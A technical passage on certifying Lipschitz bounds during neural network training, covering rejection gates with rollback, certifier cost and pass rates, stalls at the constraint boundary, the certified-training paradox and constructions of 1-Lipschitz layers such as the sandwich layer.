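- Rollback is exact. Adding a step and then subtracting it again doesn't always return the original number. In arithmetic with three significant digits, $9.96+0.126$ rounds to 10.1, and $10.1-0.126$ rounds to 9.97. The gate should copy the old weights back.

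This argument does not depend on the loss, the data or the optimiser. Calafiore and El Ghaoui (2026), in *Implicit Neural Networks as Static Controllers*, make the same observation about their acceptance test for neural controllers. The argument also does not guarantee that training will make progress, since a gate that rejects every update satisfies it. Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Safe Model Updates*, point out that doing nothing is a trivially safe update rule, provided the model was safe to begin with.

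Engineers often average the weights of several checkpoints to get a better final network. The induction covers each checkpoint but not their average, which can fall outside the permitted region because that region isn't convex. The averaged network therefore needs its own check.

### A Cholesky factorisation as the certifier

Pauli, Funcke and colleagues provide the main published example of attempting a proof after every update. They use LipSDP's block matrix as the certificate and test it by Cholesky factorisation.

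The two-neuron network for $|x|$ shows how this works. Take $L=1.1$ and set both multipliers to 1.1. The factorisation goes through the diagonal blocks in order, subtracts from each one a term that comes from the blocks before it, and needs a positive definite remainder every time. Here the remainders are

$$L^2=1.21,\qquad 2\Lambda-\tfrac{1}{L^2}\Lambda W_0W_0^\top\Lambda=\begin{bmatrix}1.2&1\\1&1.2\end{bmatrix},\qquad 1-W_1\begin{bmatrix}1.2&1\\1&1.2\end{bmatrix}^{-1}W_1^\top=0.09.$$

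All three are positive definite, so the network passes.

If an update changes $W_1$ from $(1,\,1)$ to $(1.05,\,1.05)$, the network computes $1.05|x|$, which is still within the limit, but the last remainder becomes −0.002 and the check fails. The check would succeed with both multipliers at 1.15, so keeping the old ones causes a false rejection. Pauli, Funcke and colleagues test one version that fixes the multipliers before training and another that trains them along with the weights.

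The check adds almost no computation in their method because training already uses the same Cholesky factor. Their loss includes a log-determinant barrier, a term that grows without limit as the matrix approaches the edge of the permitted region. The gradient of that term needs the inverse of the matrix, which the program computes from the Cholesky factor. A gate without a barrier would have to compute the factorisation separately.

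Their method is also milder than a full gate. They use steps small enough to stay feasible and reduce them further as training goes on, rather than rejecting updates and restoring the previous weights. They mention line search as an alternative that requires more computation. Their run times therefore include the overhead of checking every step when few steps fail, but provide little evidence about a loop with frequent rejections.

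The experiments compare the barrier with two other ways of enforcing the limit. Projection moves the weights back into the permitted set after every step. The alternating direction method of multipliers (ADMM) solves semidefinite programs during training. One task is small, with two-dimensional inputs, three classes and two hidden layers of 10 tanh neurons. The other uses MNIST digits at 14 × 14 pixels and hidden layers of 100 and 30 neurons. The bounds are means over 20 initialisations, and the times are relative to unconstrained training.

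| Task and limit | Method | Lipschitz bound | Test accuracy | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2D, limit 50 | no constraint | 10,780 | 86.8% | 1 |
| | projection | 48.3 | 90.2% | 7.35 |
| | ADMM | 46.1 | 85.1% | 78.7 |
| | barrier, fixed multipliers | 48.0 | 90.4% | 1.30 |
| | barrier, trained multipliers | 43.9 | 90.3% | 1.15 |
| MNIST, limit 20 | no constraint | 597 | 97.8% | 1 |
| | barrier, trained multipliers | 16.7 | 98.2% | 1.74 |

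On both tasks, the barrier kept the bound under the limit in every run, and accuracy did not fall. The gain on the small task is probably due to regularisation, since the unconstrained network had a very large bound and did worse on test data. An overhead of 15% to 74% is low for an LMI check at every step, though the networks were small.

An ADMM run on MNIST, from earlier work by Pauli, Koch and colleagues, took 104 times as long as unconstrained training and reached 88.3% accuracy. Its bound was 7.8, much tighter than 16.7, so the two accuracies aren't comparable.

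Pauli, Funcke and colleagues also trained Wasserstein generative adversarial networks, limiting the critic's Lipschitz constant to 1. They compared the barrier with weight clipping, which caps the size of each weight, and with a penalty on the critic's gradient. Weight clipping gave a mean upper bound of 0.0053 on the constant, far below the limit. The gradient penalty gave 1,234, which suggests but doesn't prove a violation, because the bound could be loose. Training with the barrier took about 2.4 times as long as with clipping, but it was the only method whose images looked like digits after 100 epochs (passes through the training data).

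The reported bound for the barrier was about 1.4, above the limit of 1 that training enforced. The full semidefinite program was too large for these networks, so the evaluation used a cruder certifier for all three methods, with a single multiplier and the network split in two. A certifier run after training can therefore fail to prove a bound that was proved during training. The multipliers are worth saving with each checkpoint because they make the original proof easy to repeat.

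### A gate that stops when it runs out of options

Frank and colleagues use a loop closer to the numbered procedure. They train a recurrent network to predict the motion of a simulated patrol ship, under an LMI that limits how strongly the network can amplify its input. Their loss also has a barrier, but if an update still breaks the LMI, they try up to 100 shorter steps and stop training if none satisfies it.

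All 16 of their constrained runs ended early, after 336 to 758 of the planned 2,000 epochs and about two to five hours of training. The same model without the constraint completed all 2,000 epochs in under an hour and a half, so each constrained epoch took roughly ten times as long. The overhead was smaller in *A Convex Parameterization of Robust Recurrent Neural Networks*, which also combined a barrier with backtracking. Each epoch took twice as long as it did for an LSTM, a standard recurrent network, but the models had only 10 states.

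Frank and colleagues also assume that steps are small enough that a violation changes the sign of only one eigenvalue of the certificate matrix. A program that tests only the determinant needs this assumption, because the determinant is the product of the eigenvalues and stays positive if two of them turn negative in the same step. A Cholesky factorisation doesn't need it, because the factorisation still fails in that case and so reveals the violation.

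### Rolling back on a measurement instead of a proof

Or's rollback controller uses the same loop but checks the loss on a fixed set of 16 examples that the optimiser doesn't train on. If the loss after a proposed update exceeds a moving average of earlier accepted values by more than a tolerance $\varepsilon$, the controller restores the last accepted weights and optimiser state.

In experiments with 20 random seeds and 250 steps per run, Or tested the controller on an image classifier and a small text model. Starting at step 120, he multiplied the gradients by 300 for ten updates. The controller limited the jump in loss, helped the models recover faster, and rarely rolled back outside the disturbed period. The manuscript hasn't been peer reviewed, and the disturbance was artificial and severe, so the experiments mainly show that snapshots and rollback work as a mechanism.

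Induction also applies here, but it gives a weaker guarantee. Each accepted update can raise the loss by up to $\varepsilon$ over the worst value so far, so after $t$ steps the loss on those 16 examples is only guaranteed to be at most $t\varepsilon$ above its starting value. With $\varepsilon=0.1$ and 250 steps, that allows a rise of 25. A sound Lipschitz certifier gives a limit that holds for all inputs and stays the same at every step.

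The idea of changing a program only after a proof is older than either method. Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, from the 2000s, is a program that may rewrite any part of itself once it has proved that the rewrite is worthwhile. According to *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026), this means proving that switching now has higher expected utility than continuing to search for a better change, which is much harder to prove than a Lipschitz bound. A rejection gate needs proof only that the constraint holds, because the optimiser is responsible for improvement. *Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) replaces the proof of improvement with a statistical test, which carries some risk of keeping a bad change.

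### How often to certify

Suppose each check takes $c$ seconds and a fraction $p$ of checks pass. Keeping $N$ updates then takes $N/p$ checks on average, or

$$\frac{Nc}{p}$$

seconds of certification. With 100,000 kept updates, half a second per check and a 50% pass rate, that is 200,000 checks and about 28 hours. If a gradient takes 0.02 seconds and the gate draws a new batch after every rejection, all the gradients together take a little over an hour.

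A gate can save time by checking only every $q$ steps. If a check fails, it has to discard the whole block of $q$ updates. With $g$ seconds per gradient, and $p$ now the share of blocks that pass, the total time is

$$T=\frac{N}{p}\left(g+\frac{c}{q}\right).$$

In the example, training takes 28.9 hours in total if every step is checked. Checking every tenth step takes the total down to 3.9 hours if half of the blocks pass, or 9.7 hours if only a fifth do. The lower pass rate is plausible because ten steps move the weights further than one. Checking every tenth step saves time here as long as at least 7% of blocks pass. In practice, $p$ changes during training and can fall sharply when the optimiser pushes against the limit.

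With $q>1$, no proof covers the weights inside a block, so the guarantee applies only to the checkpoints that passed. But the optimiser can then cross the forbidden region between $(4,\,0.25)$ and $(0.25,\,4)$ in a straight line, if the block ends on the far side.

Calafiore and El Ghaoui solve their LMI only once, after training. During training they only project the weights so that the controller's internal equation always has exactly one solution. If the LMI fails, they suggest retraining with a penalty on the violation, tightening the projection, changing the architecture or starting again from a certified linear controller. This approach needs very few certificates, but a failure can waste an entire training run.

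Certifying a whole region of weights at once also reduces the number of proofs. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues compute a box, or a similar simple shape, of weight settings that all meet a requirement, and then project later updates into it. Their requirement is accuracy on an earlier task, which they estimate from a finite sample, so their guarantee holds only with a stated probability. Certifying a Lipschitz limit doesn't require a sample. For the two-weight network, every setting with $0\le a\le1.29$ and $0\le b\le0.77$ has a Lipschitz constant of at most 0.994. The quarter step above lands inside this box. The gate can accept any later proposal inside the box after comparing each weight with its limits, and has to run the certifier again only when a proposal falls outside.

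## What rejection costs the optimiser

The share of checks that pass, $p$ in the cost formula above, can fall to zero, and the right fix depends on the cause. Logging the loss, gradient size, step length, certified bound and decision for every proposal is usually enough to find the cause.

### Stalling at the boundary

Take the two-weight network with the limit $|ab|\le1$ and the loss $(a-3)^2+(b-0.5)^2$, and start at $(1,1)$, where the product is exactly 1. The gradient is $(-4,1)$, so gradient descent with step size $t$ proposes the step $t(4,-1)$. The new product is

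$$(1+4t)(1-t)=1+3t-4t^2,$$

which exceeds 1 for every $t$ between 0 and 0.75. With $t=0.5$ the proposal lands on $(3,\,0.5)$, the minimum of the loss, but the product there is 1.5 and the gate refuses. It then refuses 0.25, 0.125 and every later halving.

The optimiser could still have made progress. The longer step $t=0.75$ leads to $(4,\,0.25)$, which passes the check and lowers the loss from 4.25 to 1.06. A step of $(0.5,\,-0.5)$, tangent to the boundary, leads to $(1.5,\,0.5)$, which also passes and lowers the loss to 2.25. The best permitted point is near $(2.98,\,0.34)$, where the loss is 0.027.

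The direction $(4,-1)$ is the sum of $(1.5,\,1.5)$, which points straight out of the permitted region, and $(2.5,\,-2.5)$, which runs along its edge. Only the outward part breaks the limit, but the gate discards both. Projection, covered later, keeps most of the useful part.

Whether a run stalls also depends on the optimiser. *ORACLE* (Grover, Mackey and colleagues, 2026) notes that momentum and adaptive scaling can change both the direction and the length of a gradient before it becomes an update. Adam's first step moves every weight by the same amount, so from $(1,1)$ it proposes the step $(s,-s)$. The product of the weights becomes $1-s^2$, and the gate accepts the update.

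This only postpones the stall. If the optimiser keeps using only the sign of each gradient component, it reaches $(1.5,\,0.5)$, where the gradient in $b$ is zero. It then raises $a$ alone until it gets stuck at $(2,\,0.5)$ with loss 1.

Noise from random batches can get a stalled run moving again. If each gradient component has independent normal noise with standard deviation 1, about 1.7% of very short steps from $(1,1)$ point inward and pass the check. With standard deviation 2, about 14% do. On average, the accepted steps move along the boundary in the useful direction and leave some room for later steps. The run therefore progresses slowly, with many proposals rejected for each one accepted.

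In the log, a stalled run has a flat loss, a certified bound at the limit and a gradient that stays large (length 4.1 in the example). Shortening the step doesn't help. A converged run also has a flat loss, but its gradient is small unless the constraint is holding the weights at their best permitted values. To tell that case from a stall, an engineer can remove the outward part of a refused step and test what remains. If the remainder passes the check and lowers the loss, the run has stalled.

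### Dimension

Suppose the certified set is a ball of radius $R$ in $d$ dimensions, with one dimension per weight, and the current weights $w$ lie on its surface. The optimiser proposes a step of length $s$ in a uniformly random direction $u$. If $u_1$ is the component of $u$ along $w$, then

$$\|w+su\|^2=R^2+2Rs\,u_1+s^2.$$

The step stays inside the ball exactly when $u_1\le-s/(2R)$. In high dimensions $u_1$ is approximately normal with mean 0 and variance $1/d$, so the pass rate is about

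$$\Phi\!\left(-\frac{s\sqrt d}{2R}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the standard normal distribution function. For $R=1$:

| Number of weights $d$ | Pass rate with $s=0.1$ | Step length for a 31% pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 31% | 0.1 |
| 1,000 | 5.7% | 0.032 |
| 10,000 | 3 in 10 million | 0.01 |
| 1,000,000 | effectively zero | 0.001 |

When $d$ is large, a random direction in $d$-dimensional space is almost perpendicular to any fixed direction, including the one towards the centre of the ball. From a point on the boundary, a step perpendicular to the radius always leaves the ball. To keep the pass rate constant as $d$ grows, the step size must shrink in proportion to $1/\sqrt d$.

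A little slack greatly increases the pass rate. With 10,000 weights and $s=0.1$, starting at radius 0.99 instead of 1 raises it from 3 in 10 million to all but 3 in 10 million. About two steps use up this slack, because a random step adds 0.01 to the squared radius on average and starting at 0.99 leaves only 0.0199 below the limit. Training therefore needs something that keeps pulling the weights inward, such as a barrier term in the loss.

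Tests based on samples also need slack because random variation in the sample can cause rejections. *A Bayesian Framework for Safe Optimal Control of Unknown Systems* (2026) certifies controllers by counting violations in a validation set, and it aims for a violation rate below the highest one that would pass to avoid frequent rejections.

The ball is only an illustration, because real certified sets have other shapes and gradient steps aren't random. At a flat face, half of all random directions pass, whatever the number of dimensions. At $(1,1)$, the boundary of the region $|ab|\le1$ curves the opposite way from the ball's, so a short step along the tangent stays inside. Random steps are less likely to pass at a corner than at either of these boundaries. If a gate limits each of ten layers separately and all ten are at their limits, a very short random step passes only if it shrinks all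 ten norms. Each norm shrinks with probability one half, assuming the layer has a single largest singular value, so only one step in 1,024 passes.

The formula describes the noise in a gradient better than its systematic part. A gradient step that points firmly into the feasible set passes the check in any dimension. But when the useful direction runs along the boundary, batch noise can push almost every proposed update slightly outside the set.

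The log then contains many rejected updates that exceed the limit by small amounts. The pass rate rises steadily as steps get shorter and, at a fixed step length, falls as the network gets wider. A lower learning rate helps here, but not with the noiseless stall at $(1,1)$.

### False rejection and missing feedback

Suppose the training target is $|x|$ and the network already computes it exactly, but with the rescaled weights from earlier, whose product bound is 10.1. A gate that limits the product bound to 2 rejects this network. Undoing the rescaling would lower the bound to 2, but the loss and its gradient are both zero, so the gradient gives no direction for that change.

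*Neurosymbolic Synthesis of Contraction Metrics with Certified Verification* (Preciado, 2026) analyses the same problem for contraction. The dynamical system is fixed, and the learner searches for a metric, a weighted distance whose weights may vary with the state. The metric is valid if a test function $h(x)$, computed from the metric and the dynamics, is at most 0 at every state $x$ in a chosen region.

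The verifier evaluates $h$ on a grid. If $L_h$ bounds the Lipschitz constant of $h$ and every state lies within $\tau$ of a grid point, then $h$ can rise by at most $L_h\tau$ between grid points. The verifier therefore requires

$$h(x_i)\le-L_h\tau\quad\text{at every grid point }x_i.$$

This is sound but incomplete. *Learning Certified Control using Contraction Metric* (2020) describes the same kind of check for learned controllers.

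The learner minimises the average of $\max(0,\,h(x)+\varepsilon)$ over sampled states, where $\varepsilon$ is a training margin. If $\varepsilon$ is smaller than $L_h\tau$, a metric can meet the training requirement everywhere and still fail verification. For example, with $\varepsilon=0.05$ and $L_h\tau=0.46$, a metric with $h=-0.1$ everywhere has zero loss, but the verifier rejects it.

Preciado proves that training can then stop permanently if $h\le-\varepsilon$ throughout the region and $h>-L_h\tau$ at one or more grid points. Under these conditions the loss is zero on any finite set of states. If $h<-\varepsilon$ throughout the region, the loss also stays at zero under small changes to the weights, so the gradient is zero and an optimiser without leftover momentum leaves the weights unchanged.

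Adding the failed points to the training data, a remedy that *Safe Control with Learned Certificates* describes, doesn't help in this case because those points already have zero loss.

Preciado's remedy ties the training margin $\varepsilon$ to the verifier. After each refusal, the loop sets $\varepsilon$ to at least $1.3\,L_h\tau$, so that training still rewards improvement. But retraining also changes $L_h$, so the required margin can rise as fast as the learner approaches it.

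He tested this on a two-dimensional polynomial system with 20 random seeds. Each run allowed up to 12 rounds of retraining, with at most 500 Adam steps per round.

| Grid | Training margin | Certified | Stalled | Diverged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 121 × 121 | fixed at 0.05 | 1 | 19 | 0 |
| 121 × 121 | tied to the verifier | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| 2,001 × 2,001 | fixed at 0.05 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| 2,001 × 2,001 | tied to the verifier | 19 | 0 | 1 |

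"Diverged" means that $L_h$ grew to more than 100 times its starting value. On the coarse grid, tying the margin to $L_h$ made training diverge instead of stall, and $L_h$ grew by a factor of up to 9.9 million. On the fine grid, tying the margin brought no benefit. The finer grid itself helped. One certified metric had $L_h=19.71$, so it needed a margin of 0.028 on the fine grid, which the fixed margin of 0.05 already covers. The same metric would need a margin of 0.46 on the coarse grid.

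The system is also easy to certify. The constant weighting $P=\mathrm{diag}(12,1)$ is enough to prove the required contraction rate without any learning, so the failures on the coarse grid come from the training loop and the verifier.

Fine grids quickly become impractical in higher dimensions. Preciado extrapolates from about 250,000 points in two dimensions to $2.4\times10^{11}$ in four, assuming the ratio of slack to $L_h$ stays the same.

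A second experiment confirms that some refusals were false. Preciado trained small neural metrics for a model of two connected power generators, using a verifier that divides the region into boxes. On a medium-sized region, none of the 20 metrics from his main method passed with a limit of 8,191 boxes, but two passed with the same weights and a limit of 65,535.

These loops verify between rounds of training, whereas a gate checks every update. A gate that starts from certified weights never keeps an uncertified metric and can't get stuck in this way. A gate that starts outside the certified set can get stuck, because a zero gradient produces no new proposals. Even from a certified start, a rejection provides only the information that the proposal failed, and the next gradient still comes from the loss alone.

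Calafiore and El Ghaoui suggest a retraining penalty that supplies some of the missing information. It adds the largest eigenvalue of the certificate matrix to the loss whenever that eigenvalue is positive, and the program can occasionally recompute the certificate's unknowns. They call the penalty a heuristic, and it doesn't guarantee that the next controller will pass.

The clearest sign in the log that the learner has stalled is a loss and gradient of zero alongside repeated refusals. In Preciado's runs on the coarse grid, the median learning time per round was 0.003 seconds with the fixed margin and about one second with the tied margin, probably because the fixed-margin learner had no loss left to reduce. When the loss isn't zero, an engineer can save some refused weights and run a tighter certifier on them. Any that pass were false rejections.

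### Narrow and disconnected regions

The region $|ab|\le1$ has four long arms. At $(10,\,0)$, $b$ can move by up to 0.1 in either direction, but at $(100,\,0)$ it can move by only 0.01. If batch noise changes $b$ by a normally distributed amount with mean zero and standard deviation 0.1, about 68% of proposals pass at the first point and 8% at the second. In a narrow arm, proposals can fail by raising or lowering $b$ too far, whereas near a single boundary only moves towards it can fail.

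When the constraint is an upper limit on the Lipschitz constant, the permitted region is always connected. Shrinking the last layer's weights and biases toward zero never raises the constant, so every permitted network has a permitted path to a network that always outputs zero. From there the other layers can change freely. The same argument works for the sets certified by the product bound and by LipSDP.

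But the path passes through a network that ignores its input, where the loss is usually high, so a gradient method is unlikely to follow it. A gate can therefore leave an optimiser in a poor part of the allowed region, even though the region is connected. In the log, runs from different starting weights then settle at clearly different losses, each with the bound near its limit.

Adding a lower limit can split the region. Suppose a layer computes $wx$ and must neither expand distances nor shrink them by more than half. Then $0.5\le|w|\le1$, so $w$ must lie in either $[-1,-0.5]$ or $[0.5,1]$. If every proposed step is shorter than 1, the width of the gap between these intervals, the weight can never change sign, however many proposals the gate accepts. Orthogonal convolutions, covered in a later section, also form disconnected sets.

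The certifier affects the shape as well as the size of the region. Couellan (2019), in *The coupling effect of Lipschitz regularization in deep neural networks*, compares limiting the product of the layer norms with limiting each norm separately. For two weights, separate limits give the smaller square described earlier, which is convex and has no narrow arms.

Couellan also trained a network with three hidden layers on Boston house prices. Penalising the product of norms gave lower validation errors than penalising each norm separately. This is weak evidence about robustness, because both penalised networks ended with larger product bounds (12.3 and 13.5) than the network trained without a penalty (10.0).

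### Why tighter certificates can train worse

A tighter certifier passes more networks, so the best network it passes is at least as good as the best one a looser certifier passes. Training with the tighter certifier may still end with a worse network. Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues studied this in *On the Paradox of Certified Training* (2021) for classifiers that must give the same answer for every small perturbation of an input.

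Certified training computes bounds on the class scores over all permitted perturbations and minimises the worst loss these bounds allow. Interval bound propagation (IBP), the simplest method, tracks the lowest and highest possible value of each neuron and ignores how neurons depend on one another. Tighter methods keep linear relations between neurons.

The results below are for a convolutional network on MNIST, with each pixel changed by up to 0.3. Tightness is the area under the curve of certified accuracy against perturbation size, measured on a network trained in the standard way.

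| Method for bounding the scores | Tightness | Certified accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|
| IBP | 0.73 | 86.8% |
| hBox | 1.76 | 83.7% |
| CROWN-IBP (R) | 2.15 | 75.4% |
| DeepZ | 3.00 | 69.8% |
| CROWN | 3.36 | 70.2% |

IBP also won in four of the other five combinations of dataset and network. The comparison with hBox is the most informative because hBox is provably tighter than IBP on every network. Jovanović and colleagues prove that a perfect optimiser would do at least as well with hBox, so the loss of accuracy must come from the optimiser.

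They identify two properties that make optimisation harder. One is discontinuity. For example, when $x$ ranges from −1 to 1 and $w$ is between −1 and 1, the minimum of $\mathrm{relu}(x+w)+1$ is 1, which IBP computes exactly. CROWN bounds the ReLU from below by one of two straight lines, chosen according to the range of its input. Its lower bound is 1 for $w\le0$ but $w$ for $w>0$, so it drops from 1 to almost 0 as $w$ rises past zero. Just above zero, a tiny decrease in $w$ would restore the bound to 1, but the gradient does not reflect this.

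The other property is sensitivity, which measures how complicated the bound becomes as the first layer's weights move along a line. With IBP the bound is piecewise linear. With DeepZ and CROWN it is a ratio of polynomials, whose degree can reach $6M^2$ for a network with two hidden layers of $M$ neurons, or 60,000 when $M = 100$. Such a bound can have many local optima where gradient descent gets stuck.

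Jovanović and colleagues tried to repair the tighter methods, but none of their modified versions beat IBP. Removing CROWN's switch between two lines created new jumps elsewhere, and a fully continuous version was much looser.

In *Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations* (2024), Balauca, Müller and colleagues changed the optimisation instead. They replaced the loss at the current weights with its average over small random changes to the weights, which removes the jumps and flattens sharp local minima. Calculating the average exactly takes too much computation, so they estimated it from samples.

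In their main comparison, ordinary training gave a certified accuracy of 91.23% with IBP and 90.04% with DeepPoly, which is mathematically identical to CROWN. The faster of their two smoothing methods raised DeepPoly to 91.88% and lowered IBP to 90.46%. This supports the explanation that optimisation causes the paradox, although smoothed DeepPoly beats ordinary IBP by only 0.65 percentage points. The size of the random changes also needs tuning. In one test, a standard deviation of $5\times10^{-5}$ removed a bad local minimum, but one ten times larger made the loss almost flat.

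The results don't transfer directly to a rejection gate. Certified training puts the bound in the loss, so the optimiser follows its gradient. A gate uses the bound only to accept or reject updates, so jumps in the bound can't misdirect the gradient. They can, however, make the gate accept one update and reject a similar one. The paradox is still a reason to compare certifiers for gates by the trained networks that result, as well as by tightness.

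### How often gates accept an update

Almost no papers report acceptance rates for Lipschitz or contraction gates. Researchers usually report the final accuracy, the final bound and the running time, which describe the whole run and leave $p$ unknown. All 16 of Frank and colleagues' constrained runs stopped early, which is consistent with a stall at the boundary, but the totals alone can't confirm it.

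In Preciado's other experiments with the tied margin, 19 of 20 runs certified a metric for a damped pendulum, and 13 of 20 certified a neural metric for the polynomial system. With an adaptive verifier and a fixed margin, 11 of 20 runs succeeded on a three-dimensional system. On the fine grid for the original polynomial system, the median certified run passed on its third check, after two rounds of retraining. This is the closest figure to an acceptance rate, but the loop stops at its first success, whereas an optimiser behind a gate has to keep finding acceptable updates.

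Predicting how much a gate will slow training therefore requires measuring the pass rate $p$ in a trial run. The trial should last until the certified bound reaches the limit, because before then $p$ may be close to 100% and a poor guide to the rest of training.

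## Layers that cannot exceed a Lipschitz bound

With enforcement by construction there is no pass rate to measure, because the optimiser can only propose permitted weights. For the two-weight network $a\tanh(bx)$ with limit 1, replace $\sin u$ in the earlier map with $\tanh u$ and write $s$ for $-t$:

$$a=e^{s}\tanh u,\qquad b=e^{-s}.$$

The product $ab$ is now $\tanh u$, which always lies strictly between −1 and 1. Setting $s=-\ln b$ and $u=\operatorname{artanh}(ab)$ gives any pair with $|ab|<1$ and $b>0$.

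Ordinary gradient descent now works on the loss that stalled the gate, $(a-3)^2+(b-0.5)^2$. Start at $s=0$, $u=2$, close to the point $(1,1)$ where the gate got stuck, and use a step size of 0.1:

| Step | $a$ | $b$ | $ab$ | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.964 | 4.40 |
| 1 | 1.58 | 0.61 | 0.966 | 2.03 |
| 2 | 2.52 | 0.38 | 0.968 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 3.18 | 0.30 | 0.969 | 0.07 |

The weights move a long way alongside the boundary while their product barely changes. However, the map makes the product less sensitive to $u$ as $u$ grows. The derivative of the product with respect to $u$ is $1-\tanh^2u$, which is 0.07 at $u=2$ and only 0.00018 at $u=5$, so an optimiser that has pushed $u$ to 5 needs many steps to bring the product back down.

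### Normalised and orthogonal weights

The earlier full-layer map $W=V/\|V\|$ is usually called spectral normalisation. It limits the direction $V$ stretches most, but it shrinks the others too. If $V=\mathrm{diag}(2,1)$, then $W=\mathrm{diag}(1,\,0.5)$, and ten such layers in a row reduce a signal in the second direction to about a thousandth of its original size.

An orthogonal matrix, with $W^\top W=I$, keeps the length of every vector. Most constructions start from a skew-symmetric matrix $A=V-V^\top$, which satisfies $A^\top=-A$. Prach, Brau and colleagues, in *1-Lipschitz Layers Compared* (2024), review the main ones:

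- The matrix exponential, $W=I+A+\tfrac12A^2+\dots$, is orthogonal because its transpose is the exponential of $-A$, which is its inverse.
- The Cayley transform, $W=(I-A)(I+A)^{-1}$, needs one matrix inverse instead of a series.
- The inverse square root, $W=V(V^\top V)^{-1/2}$, works on $V$ directly. A layer known as LOT computes it with ten rounds of Newton's method.

Orthogonal layers preserve a vector's length, but ReLU can reduce it by setting negative values to zero. Orthogonal networks therefore often use MaxMin, which takes the neurons in pairs and outputs the larger value and then the smaller. MaxMin only reorders the values, so it also preserves length.

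Almost-orthogonal layers (AOL) avoid both the inverse and the series. They multiply each column of $V$ by a single number:

$$W=VD,\qquad D_{ii}=\Big(\sum_j|V^\top V|_{ij}\Big)^{-1/2}.$$

To see why the norm stays within 1, write $G=V^\top V$ and use $2|pq|\le p^2+q^2$:

$$\|VDx\|^2=\sum_{i,j}G_{ij}D_{ii}x_iD_{jj}x_j\le\sum_iD_{ii}^2x_i^2\sum_j|G_{ij}|=\|x\|^2.$$

If the columns of $V$ are perpendicular, $W$ is exactly orthogonal; otherwise $W$ shrinks vectors in some directions. For example, when $V=\begin{bmatrix}1&1\\0&1\end{bmatrix}$, the singular values of $W$ are 1 and 0.41.

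### Residual layers

A residual layer adds a correction to its own input, so a signal can pass through almost unchanged. The convex potential layer (CPL) computes

$$h(x)=x-\frac{2}{\|W\|^2}\,W^\top\phi(Wx+b).$$

The layer's Jacobian is $I-\tfrac{2}{\|W\|^2}W^\top DW$, where $D$ is a diagonal matrix of the activation slopes, all between 0 and 1. The eigenvalues of $W^\top DW$ lie between 0 and $\|W\|^2$, so the Jacobian's eigenvalues lie between −1 and 1.

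The SDP-based Lipschitz layer (SLL) divides by a separate number for each neuron instead of by $\|W\|^2$:

$$h(x)=x-2W^\top T^{-1}\phi(Wx+b),\qquad T\text{ diagonal},\quad T\succeq WW^\top.$$

The same argument applies, and a version of the AOL formula with one trainable scale per neuron supplies a valid $T$.

### Deriving the sandwich layer

All these designs make each layer 1-Lipschitz separately. LipSDP can also certify networks whose individual weight matrices have norms well above 1. The sandwich layer of Wang and Manchester lets training reach such networks. The layer's derivation starts from the LipSDP inequality and has four steps.

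**Split the inequality by layer.** Measure differences in a layer's output $z$ by $\|R\,\Delta z\|$ for some matrix $R$, and let $R_-$ and $z_-$ belong to the layer before. Require each hidden layer to satisfy

$$\|R_-\Delta z_-\|^2-\|R\,\Delta z\|^2-2\Delta z^\top\Lambda(W\Delta z_--\Delta z)\ge0$$

for all $\Delta z_-$ and $\Delta z$. Start with $R_0=L\,I$ at the input, and require $\|W_l\Delta z\|\le\|R\,\Delta z\|$ at the output. Adding up all these inequalities cancels the intermediate distances and leaves the LipSDP inequality for the whole network.

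**Make the left-hand side a square.** A square is never negative, so the layer's inequality holds automatically if its left-hand side equals

$$\|R_-\Delta z_--\sqrt2\,V\Gamma\Delta z\|^2,$$

where $\Gamma$ is a positive diagonal matrix with $\Gamma^2=\Lambda$.

**Match the terms.** The terms that contain both $\Delta z_-$ and $\Delta z$ agree if

$$W=\sqrt2\,\Gamma^{-1}V^\top R_-.$$

The terms in $\Delta z$ alone agree if $R^\top R=2\Gamma(I-V^\top V)\Gamma$. This holds for $R=\sqrt2\,U\Gamma$ with $U^\top U+V^\top V=I$.

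**Generate $U$ and $V$ from free parameters.** An extended Cayley transform takes any square matrix $Y$ and any matrix $Z$ with the same number of columns, forms $M=Y-Y^\top+Z^\top Z$, and returns

$$U=(I+M)^{-1}(I-M),\qquad V=2Z(I+M)^{-1}.$$

Setting $\Gamma=\mathrm{diag}(e^{d})$ with a free vector $d$ keeps its entries positive. The last layer has no activation and uses $W_l=V^\top R_-$.

The name comes from a change of variables. With $h=Rz$, a layer becomes

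$$h=\sqrt2\,U\Gamma\,\phi\big(\sqrt2\,\Gamma^{-1}V^\top h_-+b\big),$$

so the activation sits between two matrices. This combined layer is 1-Lipschitz, although $W$ may not be.

The two-neuron network for $|x|$ shows the difference. With $L=1$ and $\Gamma=I$, choose

$$V=\tfrac{1}{\sqrt2}\begin{bmatrix}1&-1\end{bmatrix},\qquad U=\tfrac12\begin{bmatrix}1&1\\1&1\end{bmatrix}.$$

Then $W_0=(1,-1)^\top$, and the output layer may be $(1,\,1)$, which gives exactly $|x|$. Both weight matrices have norm $\sqrt2$. If each norm were limited to 1, the steepest multiple of $|x|$ the network could represent would be $|x|/2$.

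### What the completeness theorem says

Wang and Manchester prove that a feedforward network satisfies the LipSDP inequality with diagonal multipliers if and only if this map can produce its weights. The derivation above shows that weights produced by the map satisfy the inequality. For the converse, given any weights and multipliers that satisfy it, we can set $\Gamma=\Lambda^{1/2}$ and solve $W=\sqrt2\,\Gamma^{-1}V^\top R_-$ for $V$, one layer at a time. The inequality guarantees that $I-V^\top V$ is positive semidefinite, so a suitable $U$ exists. It is unique only up to a rotation, and we can choose the rotation so that $U$ has no eigenvalue of −1, so the Cayley transform can produce it.

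The map therefore produces exactly the networks that LipSDP-Neuron can certify. Training needs no solver because the optimiser adjusts the multipliers along with the other parameters.

Other layers lack this property. Wang and Manchester give a residual layer with a Lipschitz bound of 1.001 that satisfies the LMI behind SLL, but no setting of a rescaled SLL layer can produce it.

They tested how close each design could get to the slope limit by fitting a square wave, because a steeper function fits the jumps better. The networks had eight hidden layers and about 130,000 parameters. The table gives the steepest slope found, as a percentage of the limit.

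| Limit | Sandwich | SLL | Orthogonal | AOL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.9 | 99.9 | 74.1 | 77.2 |
| 5 | 99.3 | 90.5 | 72.8 | 45.2 |
| 10 | 94.0 | 67.9 | 64.5 | 47.9 |

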